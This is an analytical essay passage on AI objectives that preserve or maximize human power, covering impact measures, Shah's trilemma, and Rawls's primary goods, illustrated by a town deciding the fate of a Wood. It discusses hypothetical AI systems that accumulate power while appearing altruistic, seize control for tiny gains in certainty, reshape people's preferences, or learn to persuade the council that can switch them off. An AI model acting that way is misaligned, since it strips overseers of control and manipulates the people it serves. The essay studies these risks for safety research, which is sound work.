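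The residents' loss is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences the direction of civilization. He thinks this is more likely if AI systems have goals that cover large areas and long periods. Maximizing human power far into the future is a goal of that kind. A system pursuing it would have good reason not to make individuals' lives miserable or empty, but it could give everyone more choices while making all the large decisions itself.

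### Is empowering people almost enough?

The strongest claims for empowering people come from the forum essay on friendly AI mentioned earlier, by the researcher Jacob Cannell. Like the power theorems, Cannell's argument starts from the idea that people will need health, knowledge, wealth and influence whatever they want in the long run. The further ahead they plan, the more similar the best plans for different goals become. Cannell concludes that an AI system doesn't need a detailed model of human values, which are hard to specify and likely to change. If it makes people more powerful, they can pursue those values themselves.

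Cannell also argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would be almost the same machine. Each would predict possible futures, find a particular agent in them and estimate how much power that agent has, but the selfish AI would look for itself while the altruistic one would look for people. Most technical obstacles to building the altruistic AI would then also apply to the selfish one, and progress on either would help with the other.

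Cannell accepts that an altruistic system would begin by gathering power for itself so that it could do more for people later. For a long time it would speak and act much like a selfish system, so observers couldn't easily tell the two apart. Cannell proposes testing systems in simulated worlds, where the difference might show earlier. Until the difference showed, people would have to trust that the system would eventually use its power for them.

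Critics reply that people want many things besides power, and value enjoyment and freedom from suffering for their own sake. Someone who buys an expensive meal, takes a trip in a submarine or is tied to a tree in a protest gives up options on purpose. The hardest case is a person who, after a long life, wants to die. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so a system that maximized their empowerment would never allow it.

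One critic adds that the system would have a reason to change what people want, because it would do best if everyone cared only about power and never gave it up for anything else. Cannell answers that a system empowering people has to preserve their identity, and that it would usually gain more by improving its own abilities than by changing theirs. The first answer depends on how the system defines identity. Any realistic definition must allow a person's tastes to change, which still leaves the system room to push them in one direction.

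Cannell argues that people who spend money are often exchanging one kind of power for another. Dinner with friends, for example, costs money but strengthens friendships. Cannell concedes that a good meal eaten alone is an exception, covered by the word "almost" in the essay's title, and would use learned human values for such short-term pleasures. Cannell also thinks any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because most people who consider it would prefer to have their suffering removed. A critic points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and that many people think it is sometimes the right choice.

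The disagreement is about how much follows from the similarity between people's plans. People with very different goals may all begin by getting an education and saving money, which supports giving them education and money. But power is useful to them because they will eventually use it for different things. According to the theorems, many goals favor the same early steps, but this doesn't imply that people would be satisfied with a life made up only of those steps.

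### Limits on power

One remedy is to make human power a constraint on a system that has some other task, rather than the quantity it maximizes, as in Heitzig and Potham's rule about permissible actions. Once people had enough options, the system would have no reason to gather resources to create more. But it might still gather them to be surer of staying above the required minimum, and Bales notes that a system that values tiny increases in its probability of success can have a reason to seize control even for a modest goal. The design therefore has to limit how much certainty the system seeks, as well as how much power it tries to give people. Every available action may also break the constraint, leaving the system with no permitted choice.

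Heitzig and Potham themselves choose soft maximization. Their system usually takes the actions it rates highly but sometimes takes others, with probabilities

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ 2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the system expects after action $a$, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the system favors actions with higher $Q(a)$. This graded preference makes the system less likely to follow an error in its model to an extreme.

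How much protection this gives depends on what else the system could do. Suppose it has 1,000 ordinary actions and one drastic action that it mistakenly rates 10 bits higher. With $\beta_r=1$, it takes the drastic action 51% of the time. With $\beta_r=0.5$, it does so only 3% of the time, but if it faces the same choice 100 times, it has a 96% chance of taking the drastic action at least once. Lowering $\beta_r$ further reduces this risk, but the system then more often takes actions that it correctly considers harmful. Soft maximization is therefore better suited to choices that people can reverse afterward than to a single chance to seize control.

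Inequality aversion gives some protection against concentrated power. Heitzig and Potham find that their system would usually split resources equally between two people, unless a larger share brings disproportionately more power. Company shares work this way, because someone with 51% can decide everything, while two people with 50% each can block one another. The formula could then favor giving one person control. It also adds up only human power, so it would not register any added inequality if the system itself became far more powerful than everyone.

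Another proposal, from Heitzig and Potham, is to make the system assume that at any step it might break down, start acting at random, or turn against people and try to minimize their power. It would then have a reason not to make people depend on it. Suppose the system could raise a resident's power from 4 bits to 5 by taking over a town service, but the resident would be left with 0 bits if the system failed. With the exponents set to 1, it should take over only if the chance of failure is below about 3%. This is a sensible way to reason, but somebody has to supply the probability, and a system that estimated it for itself might be most confident when its estimate was furthest off.

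Penalizing gains in the system's own power addresses the danger more directly, but it works only if the system pursues the objective that contains the penalty. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Turner said that the approach doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system adopts the goal its designers intended. Turner also doubted that maximizing an objective was the right way to get the safety properties people want from very powerful AI. Someone could also weaken the penalty to get more work out of the system, and the interview raises the worry that people would weaken it too much. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, introduces AUP as a way to reduce a system's impact and states that it offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

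People can also limit a system's power without relying on its objective. The council could let the system draw up plans for the land while keeping the authority to approve them, the money to carry them out and the means to switch the system off. This would slow the work and give the system a reason to become good at persuading the council.

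## Whether a neutral version is possible

A council that approves every plan itself has to decide which losses matter. The designers of option-preserving objectives hoped that a formula could do without that decision, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts it. In online discussions in 2018 and 2019, Shah argued that three properties are hard to combine in an impact measure, the usual name for a penalty on side effects:

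- Objectivity: the measure doesn't depend on what people value.
- Safety: the measure rules out every catastrophic plan.
- Usefulness: the system can still do the things people want AI for.

Shah's conjecture is that no measure has all three.

### A society that cares about Go

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to combine. A system with no penalty can be useful without reference to values, and a system that fully understood people's values could be both useful and safe. Shah gives a deliberately silly example of combining objectivity and safety. Suppose a system can earn a reward of at most 1 from its task and earns 0 by doing nothing. If every other action carries a penalty of 2, the system never acts. This measure met nearly all the criteria Turner had proposed for impact measures, because none of them required the system to be able to do anything.

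To show how the three properties conflict, Shah imagines a society that prizes human superiority at games above almost everything else. For that society, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The two societies differ only in what people value, so an objective measure gives AlphaGo the same score in both.
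2. If the score is high enough to stop AlphaGo, our society loses a system it wanted.
3. If the score is low enough to allow AlphaGo, the other society suffers what it considers a catastrophe.

This argument comes close to proving that no objective measure can be safe and useful for every imaginable society. But designers only need a measure that works for people as they are, and the conjecture is unproved for them. Shah said so at the time, but still wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument didn't apply to it.

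Turner replied that a cautious system could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. The loss would be a catastrophe only for people who think a single defeat ruins everything, and Turner doubted that human goals take this form. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals, so a measure works if people can recover from whatever the system does.

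Another participant in the discussion proposed a goal that does take this form: never to cause an instance of extreme suffering. Turner answered that anyone who wanted such suffering never to happen would have to regard the universe as already partly ruined, since it has happened before. That answer works against wanting something never to happen anywhere, but not against wanting never to cause it oneself, which is how many people feel about killing or torture, however often others have done it.

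### Borrowing values through the off-switch

The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Two societies can't differ only in their values, because people with different values behave differently. In the society that loves Go, people would rush to switch AlphaGo off. AUP penalizes a system for changing its own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, which it loses when it is switched off. If winning raised the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 90%, the system would expect to lose about nine-tenths of that ability. The same formula would then give AlphaGo a high penalty in this society and a low one in the other.

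Turner expected this effect to be strong and stressed that it needs no information about values as an input. Shah liked the effect but thought a system relying on it would no longer be objective and would be better described as learning values. Shah also thought the effect would capture only some of what people want, depending on the circumstances. For example, an AUP system couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if it knew people wanted it to. Who controls the switch also matters. If the council can turn off the town's planning system and the farmers can't, the system has a reason to avoid upsetting the council.

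Shah thought researchers had neglected usefulness. Shah's test case was a system asked to design a robot to care for the elderly. Shah expected, without much confidence, that AUP would either prevent the system from doing this or be so permissive that it also allowed some catastrophic plan, partly because the same design might help someone build a dangerous AI. Another participant wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage rapid change. Success at this would transform the world about as much as failure would, so measuring the size of the change wouldn't show which had happened.

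Turner warned against concluding that a task requires knowledge of human values just because nobody has yet found a way around it. Turner guessed, with low confidence, that designers may be able to choose two of three properties: large effects, no ready-made list of what the world contains, and few assumptions about values. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) might then do small amounts of good with no such list and few assumptions about values. A system with the list might do a great deal of good and avoid catastrophe while assuming little about what people want.

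### Giving up the demand

Turner originally required impact measures to be "value-agnostic". Designers want an impact measure in case they fail to teach the system what people value. If the measure depends on what the system has learned about values, that same failure can also disable the measure. And if a measure tracked human values perfectly, designers could reverse its sign and use it as the system's goal. Turner has since withdrawn the whole list of requirements as a way to grade measures.

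Krakovna agrees with Shah, but told AXRP that it isn't necessarily important for a measure to be value-agnostic. Human preferences can enter through how the model represents the world, the weights on different options, or both. For example, a designer could include the Wood's age in the model and make losing the Wood count for more than losing the Fields.

Preferences may be necessary even to decide which effects are side effects. In the same interview, Krakovna discusses a system that builds a nuclear power plant and causes pollution, and one that finds a cure for cancer. The first should clean up the pollution, but the second shouldn't try to stop people from living longer and doing more as a result of the cure. Both effects follow from completing the task, so cause and effect alone can't determine which one the system should counteract.

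This brings back Turner's worry, since a designer who has to learn people's preferences anyway might as well teach them to the system directly. Krakovna isn't certain that the separate measure makes the problem easier. It might be easier to inspect, because people could read the part of the objective about what to avoid separately from the part that describes the task.

### Measuring freedom without judging it

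The economists who tried to rank menus by freedom faced a similar problem, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a solution. *A Measure of Freedom* (Carter 1999) defends the idea that one person can have more freedom than another in a purely quantitative sense. The defense depends on distinguishing two kinds of value. Freedom to practice a religion has specific value, which comes from the importance of religion. Freedom also has non-specific value simply as freedom, whatever people do with it. If freedom has non-specific value, it makes sense to ask how much freedom people have before asking which freedoms matter most.

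Carter measures available actions by their physical extent in space and time, to avoid counting the same option eight times under different names. Relabeling doesn't change the total, just as cutting a field into smaller squares doesn't change its area. The drawback is that someone who may walk anywhere in a large parking lot has as much of this freedom as someone who may walk anywhere in a wood of the same size. Carter can accept this because the difference between the two freedoms is one of specific value.

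An AI objective could copy this division by putting the quantity of options in one term and people's particular concerns in another. But the scale factor would then set how much a unit of sheer freedom is worth compared with, say, a unit of religious freedom. Carter's measure doesn't supply that number, and two residents who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about what it should be.

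In *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, Sugden (2003) argues that opportunity is valuable but impossible to measure. Any measure depends on a point of view from which some differences between options matter and others don't. John Stuart Mill valued freedom partly because it lets people develop in ways nobody has predicted, and no one can list in advance the options such people will care about. For example, the town's list of Wood, Fields and Housing leaves out a woodland burial ground, which a later generation might prefer to all three.

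Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, proposes an alternative that doesn't require anyone to specify the available options. It focuses on people's opportunities to make deals that benefit everyone who takes part. A planning system built on this idea would help residents find and carry out agreements about the land, without calculating each resident's empowerment in bits. It would not need a list of goals, but someone would still have to decide whose interests count, because two residents can agree to something that harms a third. The approach also takes for granted who owns what before bargaining begins.

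The distinctions Carter (2015) draws in *Value-freeness and Value-neutrality in the Analysis of Political Concepts* help explain why the two sides often misunderstand each other. Carter calls a concept value-free if its definition contains no evaluative terms, and value-neutral if it takes no side among a particular set of ethical positions. An analysis is value-independent if it is detached from all ethical concerns. Someone can choose a value-free definition for ethical reasons, so it need not be value-independent.

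Reachability is value-free in this sense, since its formula contains only steps and discounting. But the choice to use it, and to apply it to the land instead of the families' living conditions, is not value-independent. Carter's definition of neutrality also makes the designer's task easier, because it requires the designer to name the positions the objective should be neutral between. An objective might be neutral between walkers and farmers but not between either group and people who need houses.

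### Means that suit every end

Turner's theorems and Cannell's essay rely on the idea that some things are useful whatever people want. The philosopher John Rawls gave the same idea a central role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their talents, their class or their view of a good life. Since they don't know what they want, Rawls had them aim for "primary goods". The social primary goods are basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, positions of power, money, and whatever in society supports people's self-respect. Rawls assumed it is rational to want more of these whatever else one wants.

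Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why this assumption has to be neutral for the argument to work. If having more primary goods conflicted with some people's deepest aims, those people would sometimes do better with less. The choosers can't know whether they are among them, so they couldn't be sure that more is better. An AI system that increases people's power without knowing their goals is in the same position as these choosers.

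Two critics attacked the assumption in 1973. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, used the example of a socialist. In Adrian Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, the socialist would find a society built on the desire for more wealth unacceptable, and a preference for more primary goods would help create one. Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods favor individualistic lives over those that depend on particular relationships between people.

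Kis develops this objection by comparing two societies that both protect basic rights. One has private property, markets, and associations people can join and leave. The other has overlapping claims to resources, unspecified duties between relatives and neighbors, and communities people are born into. Rawls's list favors the first, because markets tend to produce more income and because Rawls ties self-respect partly to associations people freely choose.

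Goal-attainment power has the same bias. Suppose the town holds the Wood in common and decides its future by a single vote, which gives each resident 0.28 bits of power. If the system divides the land into private plots, and the list of goals covers what each owner does with their own plot, each resident has 1.57 bits. Everyone's power has increased, so Heitzig and Potham's total rises at any level of inequality aversion. But the residents can now keep one large wood only if every owner agrees, and those who valued looking after it together have lost that shared practice.

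Rawls had already given one answer in *A Theory of Justice*: nobody has to accept more than they want. This is a good answer for someone who prefers to live simply, but it is less help to Schwartz's socialist, who objects to the kind of society that the pursuit of wealth creates and can't escape that society by accepting less wealth.

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls replied that just institutions give different ways of life a reasonable chance to attract followers, and that it may not be unjust if some fail. In a later essay, *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he treats the charge of arbitrary bias toward individualism as a misunderstanding. Kis notes that Rawls explicitly rejects neutrality of outcome there. Rawls instead defends the list as suitable for free and equal citizens who disagree about how to live.

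AI designers can borrow this defense only if they accept the ideal of citizenship behind it. The defense is also narrower than they might want, because Rawls offered primary goods as a basis for choosing a society's main institutions, with basic liberties protected first. A system that used bits of power to decide where to put a road would be applying the idea to a kind of decision it wasn't meant for.

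### People who want to close options

Some people value an act because it closes an option. Suppose someone wants to enter a monastery under a vow that can't be revoked. Before the vow, they can attain two goals, monastic life and ordinary life, which gives them about 1 bit of power. Afterward, only monastic life remains, so they have 0 bits. An objective that preserves their power would favor keeping the vow available to them forever while discouraging them from taking it.

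Defenders could propose a vow that lets people leave after a year's notice. Many religious and married people live under rules roughly like this and take their promises seriously. But for someone who wants to be bound, being able to leave changes the promise. It also changes what other people can rely on, since a partner may give up a career because the promise can't be withdrawn.

A sacred site raises the problem for a whole community. Suppose some residents believe that nobody should ever be able to clear the Wood. A permanent ban on clearing it gets the relative reachability penalty of 0.66 mentioned earlier. If the town could lift the ban after ten years' notice, the penalty would be only 0.06. A conservation group might consider this an excellent compromise, but people who believe that the Wood isn't the town's to sell would still object, because the town would keep the power to sell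 it for clearing.

The same measure can also miss a desecration. If surveyors drill test holes among the sacred trees and then fill them in, every land use is as reachable as before, so the penalty is zero. The believers might still regard the loss as irreparable. Turner's reply about recoverable losses doesn't help here, because the site's meaning makes the loss permanent, and a model of the land doesn't include that meaning.

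People may also want to end a practice permanently because they think it is evil. An abolitionist wants slavery to be impossible to bring back, and sees little merit in keeping the option open in case opinions change. If the world model includes a state in which slavery is legal again, relative reachability penalizes any reform that makes that state unreachable. Heitzig and Potham's measure does much better because slavery leaves its victims with almost no power and the formula gives the powerless the most weight, but that weighting is a moral judgment about inequality.

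How serious these conflicts are depends on the baseline. Under an inaction baseline, the system gets no penalty when residents take vows or pass permanent bans by themselves, so it only has a reason to refuse to help. A system that maximizes people's options directly would be more biased, because it would have a reason to talk them out of these commitments. But if residents come to rely on the system for drafting laws and contracts, its refusal to help could be enough to prevent the commitments.

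Rawls's answer that people can decline what they don't want works in some of these cases. Someone who has no use for wealth can give it away, and the option to keep it does them little harm unless it tempts them. The believers and the abolitionist can't get what they want by declining an option, because they want nobody to have it. No setting of an option-preserving objective can satisfy both them and the people who want to keep that option, so the designer or the community has to take a side.

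### Who should choose the settings

The most modest response is to publish the settings as moral parameters, as Heitzig and Potham do. This doesn't make the input or the effects any more neutral, but it helps with justification, because residents who can see a discount factor of 0.9 can ask why their grandchildren count for so little. But the designer still makes every choice, and publishes only those they recognized as moral. A council could publish its discount factor without mentioning that an architect had listed the housing layouts separately.

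Designers could instead learn the weights from people. This makes the input more neutral by removing the designers' own opinions about which goals matter, but they still have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers. If a survey gave Housing a weight of 90%, and Wood and Fields 5% each, the penalty for building would fall from 0.66 to about 0.10. Most residents would welcome that, but the options that hardly anyone wants today would get the least protection, and those are the ones a town is most likely to lose before it learns their value. If the survey also missed the people who walk in the Wood, the council's task reward and the penalty could both leave them out, which is the shared failure Turner wanted to avoid.

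Letting the affected people choose the settings has a better claim to a neutral justification, at least if they accept the procedure. But a vote may not produce a stable answer. Suppose the town has three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Housing | Wood | Fields |
| Farmers | Fields | Housing | Wood |
| Walkers | Wood | Fields | Housing |

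In the first version of the example, a low scale factor led to Housing, a medium one to Fields, and a high one to Wood. Residents who know this will vote for whichever number gives them the land use they want. Two groups prefer Housing to Wood, two prefer Wood to Fields, and two prefer Fields to Housing. Every setting therefore loses to another, and whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the result.

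The town could avoid this by choosing settings for many future decisions at once, before anyone knows how each decision will affect them. That would make the vote fairer but also more like the choice Rawls imagined, and residents would again need some idea of what is useful whatever they turn out to want. Somebody would also have to decide who is affected, including whether to count people who would move to the town if it had more houses but don't have a vote there yet.

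A system could also act only where many settings give the same answer, so that it doesn't rely on any single one. In the town, building on an unsold Wood gets a penalty of between 0.63 and 0.67 at all three discount factors used earlier. Counting eight layouts separately lowers the penalty to 0.20 but doesn't remove it. Even with the short list of only "open land" and "Housing", building loses nearly 1 bit. The claim that building closes options therefore doesn't depend on most of the settings, but it does depend on the baseline, because the penalty is zero once the council has sold the land.

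This approach reduces the influence of arbitrary inputs, but all these settings still belong to measures that count lost options. The family waiting for a house can accept every calculation and still think having a home matters more than the lost options. Someone also has to choose which settings to use and what to do when their results conflict. If each of 20 settings would allow a harmless action 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all 20 would allow it only 12% of the time. The system would fall back on its default the rest of the time, so the choice of default would settle most cases.

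### Guidance for deployed models

AI companies mostly handle irreversible actions with written guidance that leaves the model to weigh the considerations. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions during long autonomous tasks, because a pause for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec, asking its models to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and have few side effects.

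Neither company gives a discount factor or a scale factor, so the model has to judge how long a recovery may take and how much inconvenience is justified to avoid a loss. This has advantages over a formula, because a model that understands how people use a wood can recognize that drilling in a sacred one might matter, even if nobody listed sacredness as a state. But users can't easily check which weights the model applied, or whether it would apply the same ones tomorrow.

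The guidance also leaves open whose ability to reverse an action counts. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to delete old drafts from the town's planning archive. The council can restore the drafts from backups within a week, so the deletion is easy to reverse for the clerk. But a resident whose appeal against the sale of the Wood is due tomorrow needs one of the drafts tonight. Asking the clerk for confirmation wouldn't protect the resident unless the clerk or the agent knew about the appeal.

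Both companies' guidance works best when waiting is safe. Suppose the agent has prepared the town's application for the housing grant, the deadline is midnight, and nobody on the council is answering messages. Submitting the application commits the town to clearing the Wood, and missing the deadline rules out seven of the eight layouts. Both losses would be permanent, so a preference for reversible actions doesn't settle what the agent should do. The more natural reading of the guidance is that the agent should hold back, since the council hasn't approved the commitment. That would protect the council's authority over the land but harm the families who needed one of those seven layouts.
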